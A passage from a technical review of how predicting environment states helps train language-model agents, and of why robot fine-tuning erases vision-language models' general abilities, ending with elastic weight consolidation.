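| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5 7B | 14.8 | 78.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld, Llama 3.2 3B | 2.3 | 51.6 | 55.5 | 56.2 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5 7B | 3.9 | 53.9 | 59.4 | 57.8 |
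| ScienceWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

State prediction helped slightly in all six cases. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with a test of 128 tasks, which would make the gain over imitation six or seven tasks per model. In rooms not seen in training, the 8B model improved much more, from 63.3% to 78.1%, while the other two gained 3.1 and 6.2 points. The advantage remained after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises the tasks and training reinforces successful attempts. The three models then solved about 97% of ALFWorld tasks if they had started with state prediction, compared with 91% to 94% if they had started with imitation alone.

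Some of the gain may come from longer training. Zhang and colleagues say that they gave every method the same number of weight updates, but their published ALFWorld settings, which list two passes over the data, are hard to reconcile with this. At the same batch size, a single pass over 189,279 transitions takes 4.5 times as many updates as two passes over 21,031 expert steps.

The other reason is that a second team found no clear gain in a reproduction with Qwen2.5 7B. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports averages on ALFWorld of 82.5% for imitation alone and 83.1% with state prediction added, a difference well within the variation between runs.

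### Grading the meaning of a prediction

The second team objects to next-token loss mainly because it rewards exact wording. If the target text is "You arrive at countertop 1", the loss penalizes most of the words in "You are now at the countertop", even though that prediction is just as good. In the team's own method, Reinforcement World Model Learning (RWML), the model reasons in writing about what the action will do and then states its prediction in its own words.

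An embedding model then compares the prediction with what really happened. Embedding models turn a text into a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. With $\hat{s}'$ for the predicted state and $E$ for the embedding model, the distance and the reward are

$$d = 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{s}'), E(s')\big), \qquad r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

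where the threshold $\tau$ is 0.2 for ALFWorld. The model makes eight predictions for each transition, and training favours those that beat the group's average. If two of the eight pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful prediction then gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7, and each failed one gets −0.6. If all eight pass, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing, so it makes sense that the team discarded most of the easy transitions.

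The transitions came from Qwen2.5 7B's own attempts at 2,048 ALFWorld tasks. Training used no demonstrations and no information about whether the attempts had succeeded. Even so, the model's success rate rose from 13.0% to 32.6%. Qwen3 8B improved from 31.9% to 38.8% on τ² Bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests by talking to a simulated user and calling software tools. Ordinary next-token training on the same transitions lowered the success rates to 2.8% on ALFWorld and 27.9% on τ² Bench.

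In a control experiment, the team repeated the training but rewarded any well-formed answer, whether or not the prediction was right. This version reached only 15.1% on ALFWorld and 32.2% on τ² Bench, which suggests that the models gained more from the full training than familiarity with the format. The share of invalid or unhelpful actions in ALFWorld also fell from 59% to 39% after the full training.

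The 19.6-point gain starts from a very low base, and imitation took the same model to 82.5%. RWML is more useful as preparation for reinforcement learning. RWML followed by reinforcement learning reached 87.9% on ALFWorld without any demonstrations, compared with 81.0% for reinforcement learning alone and 80.4% for reinforcement learning after next-token state prediction.

Comparing overall meaning also has a weakness, because a prediction can be close in meaning to the real result but wrong about the object needed for the task. In one published example, the task requires a knife, and the trained model predicts that a countertop holds a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The countertop actually held butter knives, forks, a spoon and other kitchen items, but nothing labelled a knife in ALFWorld.

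Human judges checked 100 predictions from each version of the model and counted a prediction as correct only if it included everything important for the task. By that standard, accuracy on ALFWorld rose from 11% to 67%. When the automatic reward was used to score a larger sample, accuracy rose from 16.8% to 76.2%. The reward somewhat overstates accuracy, but the human judgments confirm that the model improved.

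The larger gain, 6.9 points on τ² Bench, depends partly on a measure of wording. Replies from software tools consist of named fields, and a missing field barely changes the embedding, so the team graded those replies with Rouge-L, the word-overlap score that Xiang and colleagues used for plans. With embeddings alone, the gain was 2.8 points.

### Which facts are worth predicting

RWML grades more loosely, but the target is still the whole next observation. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong target, because an observation contains whatever the environment happens to show and may omit what the agent needs to know. Suppose an agent holding a cup stands at a closed microwave and heats the cup. The next observation is "You heat the cup 1 using the microwave 1." That sentence doesn't show that heating works with the door closed, or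 that the cup stays in the agent's hand and can go straight to the cabinet.

Their alternative, Agent-Authored World Modeling (AAWM), builds a target for each step of a recorded episode:

1. The model states three things it believes about how the environment works and asks three questions whose answers could change its next action.
2. A search finds three recorded transitions relevant to each belief and each question.
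3. A 30-billion-parameter model reads this evidence, corrects mistaken beliefs, answers the questions it can and writes a short paragraph.
4. The agent's model trains to produce that paragraph from the current observation.

The prompt in the last step contains no action, so the model learns to state the rules that matter in its situation rather than to predict the next state in the strict sense. Those rules can be specific to the simulator. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent can heat a cup with a closed microwave without putting the cup inside, which is useful to know there but wouldn't work in a real kitchen.

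Cai and colleagues compared the two targets on ALFWorld. In the table, "imitation" means a small amount of it, on only 32 episodes.

| Model | Training after the prediction stage | No prediction stage | Next observation | AAWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Imitation | 12.0 | 3.1 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Imitation | 28.4 | 49.6 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71.6 | 13.2 | 70.6 |
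| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 76.8 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 84.6 | 86.7 | 90.1 |

AAWM scored higher than next-observation prediction in every row, but how much the prediction target matters depends on the model. With imitation alone, the 7B model gained 21 points from predicting plain observations, and AAWM added another 3.8, which is less than the standard deviation between runs. Predicting observations seriously harmed only the 1.5B model, and only when little or no imitation followed.

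That pattern helps reconcile the studies. A model that has just been trained to write observations may have to relearn how to act. Zhang and colleagues followed state prediction with training on thousands of expert steps and saw a small benefit. The RWML team's next-token version had no second stage, and its success rate fell to 2.8%.

Cai and colleagues have good evidence that training on plain observations is inefficient. AAWM used 46% fewer target tokens on ALFWorld. When they trained the 1.5B model on equal numbers of tokens from each method, AAWM reached between 19.6% and 25.0%, and next-observation prediction never exceeded 5.4%. But preparing the ALFWorld paragraphs meant processing about 48 million input tokens and generating 4 million, to save about 3 million target tokens in training.

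Shortening the target is not enough on its own to raise the score. When the target described only what had changed, the 1.5B model scored 9.4% in a single run, compared with 12.0% with no prediction stage. People who checked 40 examples of AAWM's paragraphs found that the recorded evidence supported the claims in only 70% of them.

Zhang and colleagues support training models to predict the next state, but for shopping pages and search results they trained on summaries instead of the full text. They had found that predicting retrieved documents in full worked poorly, since many of the words had little to do with the search.

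### Predicting the state while reasoning

Another option is to make the prediction part of each decision. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call their version SPA, short for "self-experience agent". Before giving each action, the model describes the current state, usually writes a plan, and describes the state it expects to reach.

The training examples come from the model's own play. Software replaces both state descriptions with the true states from the simulator and leaves the plans and actions as the model wrote them. The model is finetuned on these corrected examples and then trained with reinforcement learning.

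The main tests were three small puzzles: Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets; FrozenLake, where the player crosses slippery ice without falling into holes; and Sudoku on a 4×4 grid. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 17.2 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.6 | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, with positions described in words | 52.7 | 27.6 | 39.1 |
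| SPA, finetuning only | 8.3 | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| SPA, finetuning and reinforcement learning | 59.8 | 70.9 | 59.6 |

Only part of the improvement in Sokoban from 25.6% to 59.8% comes from predicting states. SPA also adds a line to the input that gives the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets, and that line alone brings the score to 52.7%. In FrozenLake, by contrast, most of the gain comes from finetuning. On both puzzles, finetuning alone made the model worse, and the benefit appeared only after reinforcement learning.

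The corrections are essential. When Chen and colleagues left the model's own mistaken state descriptions in the Sokoban data, the final score was 39.2%, lower than without the finetuning stage. SPA therefore needs a simulator that provides its true state, which a robot in a real home does not have.

During reinforcement learning, the share of correctly predicted Sokoban states rose from 31.9% to about 47% and then levelled off, while the success rate kept rising. This fits Cai and colleagues' view that an agent can decide well without predicting everything.

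Training on Sokoban did not help the model on another game, FrozenLake, where it scored 15.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 17.2%. Chen and colleagues also tried SPA on ALFWorld with a half-billion-parameter model, and success rose from 30.4% to 52.1%. They ran each experiment only once.

All these environments are textual or highly simplified. ALFWorld most resembles a household, but like VirtualHome it reduces physical actions to single commands. Sokoban and FrozenLake have positions and obstacles, but only on a tiny grid. Sudoku, web shopping and customer service are not physical, so gains there show that a model can learn an environment's rules but don't show that it has gained embodied knowledge.

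### Effects on general ability

Only the RWML team measured general ability. Zhang et al., Cai et al. and Chen et al. report only how well their models did as agents or puzzle solvers. The table compares Qwen2.5 7B before and after training on the ALFWorld transitions with either next-token loss or RWML.

| Test | Base model | Next-token loss | RWML |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 77.26 | 67.16 | 74.88 |
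| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.34 | 68.39 | 69.32 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 75.40 | 71.60 | 75.40 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 91.66 | 90.45 | 91.28 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 32.83 | 25.25 | 28.79 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 19.23 | 15.38 | 16.48 |

Next-token training lowered the model's scores by 4.9 points on average, and RWML lowered them by 1.9. The clearest difference is in general knowledge, where the score dropped ten points after next-token training on a test with thousands of questions. Some other differences are tiny. The two methods are seven answers apart on the 198-question GPQA-Diamond, and the programming scores are consistent with a difference of two problems.

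Qwen3 8B's scores fell less after training on τ² Bench, by an average of 1.3 points with next-token loss and 0.5 with RWML. The base models also differed, so the smaller drop may not be due to using customer-service data instead of household data.

The team attributes RWML's smaller losses in general ability to reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own outputs. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The next-token version used twice the learning rate, and RWML's objective includes a KL penalty. The next-token version also practised answering without reasoning, which could hurt it on tests where reasoning helps.

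These scores also come from models that had finished only the prediction stage. The most successful ALFWorld agents were trained further with imitation or reinforcement learning, and the team did not report those agents' scores on the six tests.

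## Why training on actions erases language ability

Next-token training on ALFWorld text lowered Qwen2.5 7B's scores on general tests by about five points. Training a vision-language model to move a robot usually lowers them far more. In *ChatVLA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA, an open robot model with seven billion parameters, on 13 tests of reading, reasoning and image understanding, and it scored zero on every one. They also trained a smaller vision-language model on robot demonstrations alone. It scored zero on all six tests they gave it and answered questions with what they describe as "murmuring".

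Several mechanisms can cause such a loss, and ordinary robot training tends to set them off together.

### Shared weights and narrow data

The same weights in a backbone support both language and robot control. Each training step moves them in the direction that lowers the loss on the current examples, which may raise the loss on everything else. Write $\nabla L$ for the gradient of a loss, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and $\eta$ for the step size. After one small step on robot data, the loss on general data changes by about

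$$\Delta L_{\text{general}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{general}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{robot}}$$

A model with only two weights might have a general gradient of (1, −2) and a robot gradient of (3, 2). Their dot product is 3 − 4 = −1. A training step on the robot loss, with a step size of 0.01, lowers that loss by 0.13 and raises the general loss by 0.01. During pretraining, a later batch of text would reverse such a small rise. A robot-only run has no text batches, so the rises can add up over tens of thousands of steps.

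Robot data is also narrow. *MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that finetuning on sparse, task-specific demonstrations makes a model rely on accidental patterns in the data. It cites earlier studies that found damage inside finetuned VLAs. In one, a visual encoder's depth maps were detailed before robot training but blurred and nearly uniform afterwards. Others found that VLAs attended to irrelevant parts of the image or were too sensitive to the wording of an instruction.

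Experiments suggest that it is hard to protect a model's language layers while training it to act. A small VLA with all its weights trainable succeeded on 13.5% of familiar tasks in SimplerEnv, a simulated tabletop benchmark, but on none with its language layers frozen. Freezing the language layers of a different small model lowered its success rate on LIBERO from 83% to 29%. These models apparently needed substantial changes to their language layers to learn to act.

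### Outputs unlike anything in pretraining

Many VLAs divide the range of each movement into small intervals and give each interval its own token, so a command to the arm becomes a short string of tokens. The base model has never seen such a string follow a picture and a sentence, so it gives these tokens almost no probability. A token with a probability of 0.00001 adds −ln 0.00001 ≈ 11.5 to the loss, compared with 0.7 for a word with a probability of 0.5.

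The quickest way to lower the training loss is to make action tokens likely after any image, whatever the accompanying text. Every example in a robot dataset ends in an action, so nothing in the data discourages this. The finetuned model may then respond with arm movements when asked what colour a cup is.

Training on unfamiliar outputs doesn't always erase this much language ability. *Actions as Language* (2025) found that OpenVLA and a related model, ECoT, had lost much of their base VLM's ability. But in its own experiments, two variants answered questions about images about equally well, even though only one wrote its actions in plain language. Both used LoRA, which the study credits with most of the protection. The output format probably does more damage when training can change the weights a lot.

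### Gradients from an untrained action module

Other VLAs avoid action tokens by attaching an action expert, a separate network that outputs continuous movements. The expert usually starts with random weights, and the gradients from its errors also update the backbone.

Suppose the backbone supplies two features, $h = (1, 0)$, where the first signals a cup in the picture and the second signals printed text. The action expert has random weights $w = (-0.5, 2)$ and outputs $w \cdot h = -0.5$, but the correct movement is 1. For a squared error, the gradient with respect to the features is

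$$2(w \cdot h - 1)\,w = (1.5, -6)$$

Training therefore raises the text signal four times as fast as it lowers the cup signal. Both changes result entirely from the random values of $w$. The action expert's weights soon improve, but no term in the loss restores the backbone's old features.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the forgetting comes from this early period. A clean test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same data, blocking the action expert's gradients in one of them for the first part of training.

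### Instructions that carry no information

A robot can also learn its tasks without needing to understand language. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace the problem to the way people collect demonstrations. An operator typically repeats one task in a fixed scene, so a picture of a cabinet nearly always comes with the instruction to open it. Write $v$ for the picture, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action. The information that the instruction and the action share, once the picture is known, can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction:

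$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

If each scene has only one possible instruction, the right-hand side is zero and the instruction cannot help predict the action. With four equally likely instructions per scene, the right-hand side is two bits.

Lian and colleagues trained a VLA built on Qwen3-VL without showing it any instructions, to test how well it could perform using vision alone. The table compares its success rates with those of the ordinary version.

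| Test | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tabletop tasks | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

LIBERO Goal is the exception because several of its tasks share the same scene, so a bowl might belong in the drawer or on the stove. The 9.8% is about what choosing randomly among its ten tasks would give. The version without instructions also failed almost completely in SimplerEnv, whose scenes look different from its training data.

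These results show that a policy can do well on much of the standard test material without language, but not that ordinary VLAs ignore their instructions. The 97.4% on LIBERO Goal means that this VLA used its instructions when the task required them.

Lian and colleagues also argue that language ability decays when instructions are redundant. Training then does little to preserve the model's language processing, while gradients from the robot data continue to change the shared weights. In their examples, the ordinary VLA begins a sensible answer to a calculus problem and then produces repetitive gibberish. It loses coherence even when the prompt contains only text.

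Their remedy, LangForce, adds a term to the training objective that rewards actions for revealing which instruction the robot was given:

$$\log p(\ell \mid a, v) - \log p(\ell \mid v)$$

Suppose the picture alone makes "put the bowl on the stove" 10% likely, and seeing the arm move towards the stove raises this to 80%. The term is then ln(0.8/0.1) = ln 8 ≈ 2.1. If the picture alone already makes the instruction certain, the term is at most zero. The model trained this way solved the calculus problem. It also controlled robots better, with a success rate of 66.5% in SimplerEnv against 55.2%. On a real arm, it put the right vegetable in the basket in 97 of 120 trials, against 71.

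The gains in robot control are convincing, but the explanation for why language ability survives is less convincing. LangForce represents the action in this term with internal features computed from the picture alone. Those features can't contain anything about the instruction that the picture lacks, so training on the term is close to training the model to predict instructions from pictures. Lian and colleagues also tried plain training of that kind. The resulting model stayed fluent, but when asked what "VLA" means, it replied that VLA was a blue cloth.

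All three versions passed gradients from a new action expert into the backbone, yet they kept different amounts of language ability. So those gradients can't be the only cause of forgetting, or at least other parts of the training can offset them. But the evidence on language consists of a few example conversations, and Lian and colleagues concede that LangForce may still lose some ability to discuss images.

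All these mechanisms push the fine-tuned model's outputs away from the base model's. Some researchers use that distance, measured as KL divergence, to predict forgetting.

### How large the loss is

The best-known measurements come from *PaLM-E*, a 2023 Google project in which Driess, Xia and colleagues joined the PaLM language model to an image encoder and trained the combination on images, questions and robot plans. They then compared it with the original PaLM on 21 language tests. Four required the model to generate an answer, and 17 tested understanding, mostly with multiple-choice questions.

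| Model | Generation, before → after | Relative change | Understanding, before → after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-E 12B | 32.4 → 4.1 | −87.3% | 64.7 → 55.0 | −15.0% |
| PaLM-E 84B | 47.8 → 18.4 | −61.6% | 72.3 → 69.2 | −4.3% |
| PaLM-E 562B | 53.8 → 51.7 | −3.9% | 78.2 → 78.5 | +0.4% |

PaLM-E's larger language models kept much more of their language ability than its smallest, which had eight billion parameters and lost most of its ability to generate answers. People who build VLAs can rarely take advantage of this, because their backbones often have only two to eight billion parameters so that a robot can respond quickly.

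PaLM-E is limited evidence about the effect of training on actions. Only 8.9% of its training examples came from robots, and most of the rest were web images with accompanying text. The model also wrote its plans in words, and other software controlled the robot's movements. The smallest version lost most of its language ability without ever producing a motor command, and much of that loss must therefore have come from ordinary image training.

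The losses in understanding look smaller partly because models can get some answers right by guessing. On Winogrande, where each question has two possible answers, guessing scores 50% on average. The smallest model fell from 68.3% to 55.3%, a relative loss of 19%, but its margin over guessing shrank from 18.3 points to 5.3, a loss of 71%.

Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme collapse in *TwinBrainVLA*. After they finetuned the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on robot data alone, its score on a test called POPE fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of general data did not prevent the decline. They conclude that standard finetuning "effectively erases" the vision-language model's general abilities.

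POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, such as whether there is a chair. Half of the objects it asks about are absent, so a blind model that always said "yes" would be right half the time. Losing the ability to see or recognise chairs would push accuracy towards 50%, not towards zero. A score of 0.04% means that the model almost never gave a usable answer. (Some evaluations report POPE as an F1 score, which would also fall to zero if the model said "no" every time. That too would be a fault in how it answers, not evidence of blindness.)

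The knowledge may well have survived. Suppose a picture contains a chair, and the finetuned model gives "yes" a probability of 0.0008, "no" 0.0002 and action tokens nearly all the rest. It will fail the question almost every time, even though "yes" is four times as likely as "no". Yu and colleagues did not compare the probabilities of the two words or test whether the ability would return with brief retraining, so their result doesn't show whether the model had lost its knowledge of what chairs look like.

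### Lost knowledge or lost habits

The idea that knowledge can survive a collapse in scores has a name from research on text models. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) proposed that performance depends on two things:

$$\text{task performance} = \text{task alignment} + \text{underlying knowledge}$$

Task alignment is the model's ability to apply what it knows to the task at hand. A product would describe the relationship better than the plus sign does, because a model that knows everything but can't apply any of it will score near zero. "Spurious forgetting" means that the model has lost task alignment but still has the knowledge.

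*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that alignment is often shallow, extending only a few tokens into an answer. If finetuning changes those opening tokens, the rest of the answer goes wrong too, even though the internal representations are intact. A VLA that opens every reply with an action token would be an extreme case.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites evidence that a different prompt or brief training on a few old examples can restore a lost ability. It also points out that accuracy measured at a single moment can't show whether knowledge is gone or hidden, and that researchers still don't know what hides it.

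Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to robots. Part of their evidence comes from DiffusionVLA, a robot model whose training data includes short reasoning phrases with the actions. The phrases follow fixed templates and contain nothing about documents or science diagrams, but the model can still answer some questions about both. They trained their own model, ChatVLA, on robot data with these phrases first, then added a smaller share of ordinary image-and-text data. Qwen2-VL in the table is the base model.

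| Test | Qwen2-VL | DiffusionVLA | ChatVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 41.1 | 17.2 | 37.4 |
| MMStar (visual reasoning) | 48.0 | 21.1 | 47.2 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 74.7 | 43.1 | 67.6 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 79.7 | 7.5 | 71.2 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 88.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 |

Zhou and colleagues also varied the ratio of image-and-text data to robot data in the last phase. A ratio of one to three gave the best results on the broader tests, including MMMU and MMStar. Larger shares of image-and-text data helped only slightly on some other tests, such as TextVQA. They take this as a sign that a small amount of image-and-text data is enough to "reactivate" the old ability.

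The recovery is impressive, but it doesn't directly test the paper's theory, because the model that had scored zero was never retrained. ChatVLA was trained on reasoning phrases from the start, so its language ability had probably not collapsed. It also has separate layers for robot control and for language, and the first phase of training uses only the robot control layers, so the language layers presumably didn't change during that phase.

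Relearning could also explain some of the scores. The added data includes TextVQA's own training material, so a high TextVQA score is weak evidence that the ability survived robot training. MMMU is better evidence because the added data contains little of the specialist knowledge it tests. ChatVLA came within four points of the base model on MMMU, so robot training probably did not erase the knowledge behind those answers.

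The remaining gap suggests that some knowledge was lost, not just hidden. ChatVLA's deficit was concentrated in art theory, laboratory medicine, pharmacy, literature and psychology, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the added data containing no expert knowledge of these fields. But if the pharmacy knowledge had only been hidden, practice at answering any kind of question should have brought it back. Needing pharmacy data to recover it suggests that it was lost. The blurred depth maps that Huang and colleagues describe also seem to show damage to the features themselves, which a change in answering habits can't explain.

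Spurious forgetting is therefore a good explanation for scores that fall to zero, but not for every point lost. To separate spurious forgetting from actual loss of knowledge, researchers could briefly retrain a collapsed model on questions from one field and test it on others.

### Why old robot tasks are easier to keep

In apparent contrast to all this, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that large VLAs can learn one robot task after another and lose almost nothing. The study trained models on the ten tasks of each LIBERO suite in sequence. Let $s_k(j)$ be the success rate on task $k$ after the model has learned task $j$, and let $K$ be the number of tasks. The forgetting of task $k$, written $F_k$, is its initial success rate minus its average success rate over all later stages:

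$$F_k = s_k(k) - \frac{s_k(k+1) + \dots + s_k(K)}{K-k}$$

If a model's success rate on the first of three tasks is 90% after it trains on that task, 80% after it trains on the second, and 70% after it trains on the third, its forgetting on the first task is 90 − (80 + 70) / 2 = 15 points.

When a fifth of the data from each earlier task was kept and mixed into later training, a method called replay, the VLA GR00T N1.5 forgot an average of 2.7 points. Another VLA, π0, improved on its earlier tasks by an average of 1.6 points. A small model trained from scratch forgot 24.5 points. When only 2% of the old data was kept, the VLAs forgot 10 to 20 points and the small models 40 to 50.

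Pretrained VLAs resist forgetting only when training replays some old data, though a small amount is enough. Without any, forgetting on LIBERO Object was about 70 points for π0 and 75 for GR00T. EWC, which penalizes changes to important weights, barely helped.

Language is harder to protect in this way. All the LIBERO tasks require the same kind of output for the same arm, so learning a new task also exercises many of the skills behind the old ones. Learning to move bowls doesn't exercise the ability to answer questions about a document, which requires a different kind of output. The experiments also measured only success on robot tasks, most of which a model can complete from the picture alone.

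The study does add evidence for hidden knowledge. After π0 forgot a task, retraining on that task's full data restored peak performance in 6% to 11% of the original number of training steps, compared with 33% to 187% for the small model. Some of π0's speed may come from general practice with LIBERO, since it had learned other tasks before returning to the old one. Measuring how quickly the same model learns a task it has never seen would show how much of the speed comes from that practice.

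The researchers also swapped parts between versions of π0 from before and after it trained on a new task. Performance on the old task fell more with the newer backbone and older action module than with the older backbone and newer action module. Most of the drop therefore comes from changes in the backbone, which also holds the language ability. The backbone may still retain knowledge of the old task, though, in shifted features that the older action module can't use.

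### What each measure misses

Part of the disagreement about forgetting comes from the way researchers measure it.

| Measure | What it detects well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Small changes in predicting text | Image understanding, and whether the model responds to questions at all |
| Questions with generated answers | Whether the model gives usable answers | Knowledge behind an answer in the wrong format |
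| Questions scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed options | Knowledge that the model no longer expresses | Loss of the ability to write an answer |
| Reasoning tests | Errors that build up over a long answer | Whether the model lost knowledge or only the habit of reasoning step by step |
| Free conversation | Incoherence, and replies that turn into robot commands | Gradual losses, and any subject the conversation doesn't touch |

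Perplexity can exaggerate how much language ability a model has lost. If finetuning shifts 90% of the probability at every position to action tokens but leaves the relative probabilities of ordinary words unchanged, each word's probability falls to a tenth and perplexity rises tenfold. Yet with the action tokens blocked, the model would produce exactly the same text as before. Perplexity can also miss lost ability, since a VLA might predict plain text well but output action tokens whenever the input includes a picture.

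Perplexity is also easy to misread. Lian and colleagues measured how well their models could predict LIBERO Goal instructions from pictures alone. Perplexity was 4,964 for the ordinary VLA and 12,965 for LangForce, and they count the higher figure as a success because the picture shouldn't reveal the task. But a model that assigned equal probability to the suite's ten instructions would have a log loss of only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 for a whole instruction, while LangForce's perplexity corresponds to about 9.5 per token. Both models predict these simple sentences poorly, and LangForce's higher perplexity could just as easily reflect worse language ability.

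Scores on generated answers depend on both what a model knows and whether it replies in the expected format, which is how a model can score far below chance on POPE. Robot researchers could avoid this problem by using the two-choice test that Drożdż and Heilbron used for object tracking. They should still test generated answers as well, because a household robot that knows the answer but can only reply with arm movements can't help someone who asks it a question.

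Conversations reveal faults that no standard test measures, such as the reply about the blue cloth, but they are also easy to judge too kindly. When asked the same question, the LangForce model gave a fluent list of meanings for "VLA", beginning with the Very Large Array, a radio telescope that it placed in Spain instead of New Mexico. Lian and colleagues don't show the base model's answer, so we can't tell whether robot training caused the mistake.

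## Limiting how far the weights move

Forgetting starts when training changes shared weights, so the most direct way to protect against it is to restrict those changes. Freezing every weight would preserve all of a model's general ability but stop it from learning anything, so the useful methods restrict some changes more than others.

### Elastic weight consolidation

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) for networks that learn one task after another. A large network can usually perform a task equally well with many settings of its weights, so a good setting for the new task probably exists close to the old one. EWC steers training towards it by penalizing each weight for moving away from its old value, with a stronger penalty on weights that matter more to the old task.

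The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $D_{\text{old}}$ for the old data and $D_{\text{new}}$ for the new. If the two datasets are independent,

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}, D_{\text{new}}) = \log p(D_{\text{new}} \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the new-task loss with its sign reversed. The second contains everything the old data implies about the weights, and ordinary finetuning leaves it out. Nobody can compute that term exactly for a large network, so EWC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces a complicated distribution with a Gaussian centred on its peak. The peak is $\theta^*$, the weights at the end of the old training. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, which gives

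$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^\top F\,(\theta - \theta^*) + \text{constant}$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum it equals the curvature of the old loss, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away. The approximation has no linear term because the slope of a loss is zero at its minimum.

The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which for GPT-Neo would mean more than a quintillion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, with one value $F_i$ per weight. This remains common practice, according to *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025). The training loss becomes

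$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. Kirkpatrick and colleagues write $\lambda/2$ where Xiang and colleagues write $\lambda$, so the same protection has a $\lambda$ twice as large in the original notation.

Suppose one weight has a Fisher value of 4 and another has 0.01, and training moves both by 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value Xiang and colleagues used for GPT-Neo, the penalties are

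$$0.5 \times 4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 \times 0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 0.00005$$

The second weight would have to move by 2, twenty times as far, to add as much to the loss as the first does. Training can therefore change it almost freely to learn the new task.

Strictly following Bayes' rule would fix the value of $\lambda$. When both losses are averages over examples, $\lambda$ in the original notation should equal the number of old examples for each new one. Pretraining datasets are so much larger than any collection of household exercises that this $\lambda$ would barely let the weights move. In practice, researchers tune $\lambda$ to get the balance they want between old and new abilities, and the probabilistic argument mainly justifies the shape of the penalty.

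Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested whether the penalty for moving a weight needs to vary from weight to weight. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each of which shuffled the pixels of every image in its own fixed pattern. An equal penalty on every weight preserved much of the network's performance on the first task but prevented it from learning the second properly. With EWC, which varies the penalty, the network learned the second task and still performed well on the first.

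They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn and capped its score on each game at 1, which represents human level. Without EWC, its total score stayed below 1 because it kept forgetting how to play earlier games. With EWC, it learned to play several. This is weaker evidence for EWC itself, because the agent also had a few weights and a separate store of recent experience for each game.

### Estimating which weights matter

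The diagonal Fisher value of a weight measures how much the model's predictions change when that weight changes slightly:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The outer average is over old inputs $x$, and the inner one is over answers $y$, weighted by the probability the model gives them. For a language model, $x$ could be the start of a passage and $y$ the next token. A weight with gradients of 2 and −2 on two equally likely cases has a Fisher value of 4, while a weight with gradients of 0.1 and −0.1 has a value of 0.01.

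Computing the inner average exactly would take far too much computation, because it needs a gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position. One shortcut is to sample a token from the model's predictions. Another, called the "empirical Fisher", is to use the token that actually came next in the text. Xiang and colleagues' formula uses the empirical Fisher, averaging squared gradients of the pretraining loss over samples.

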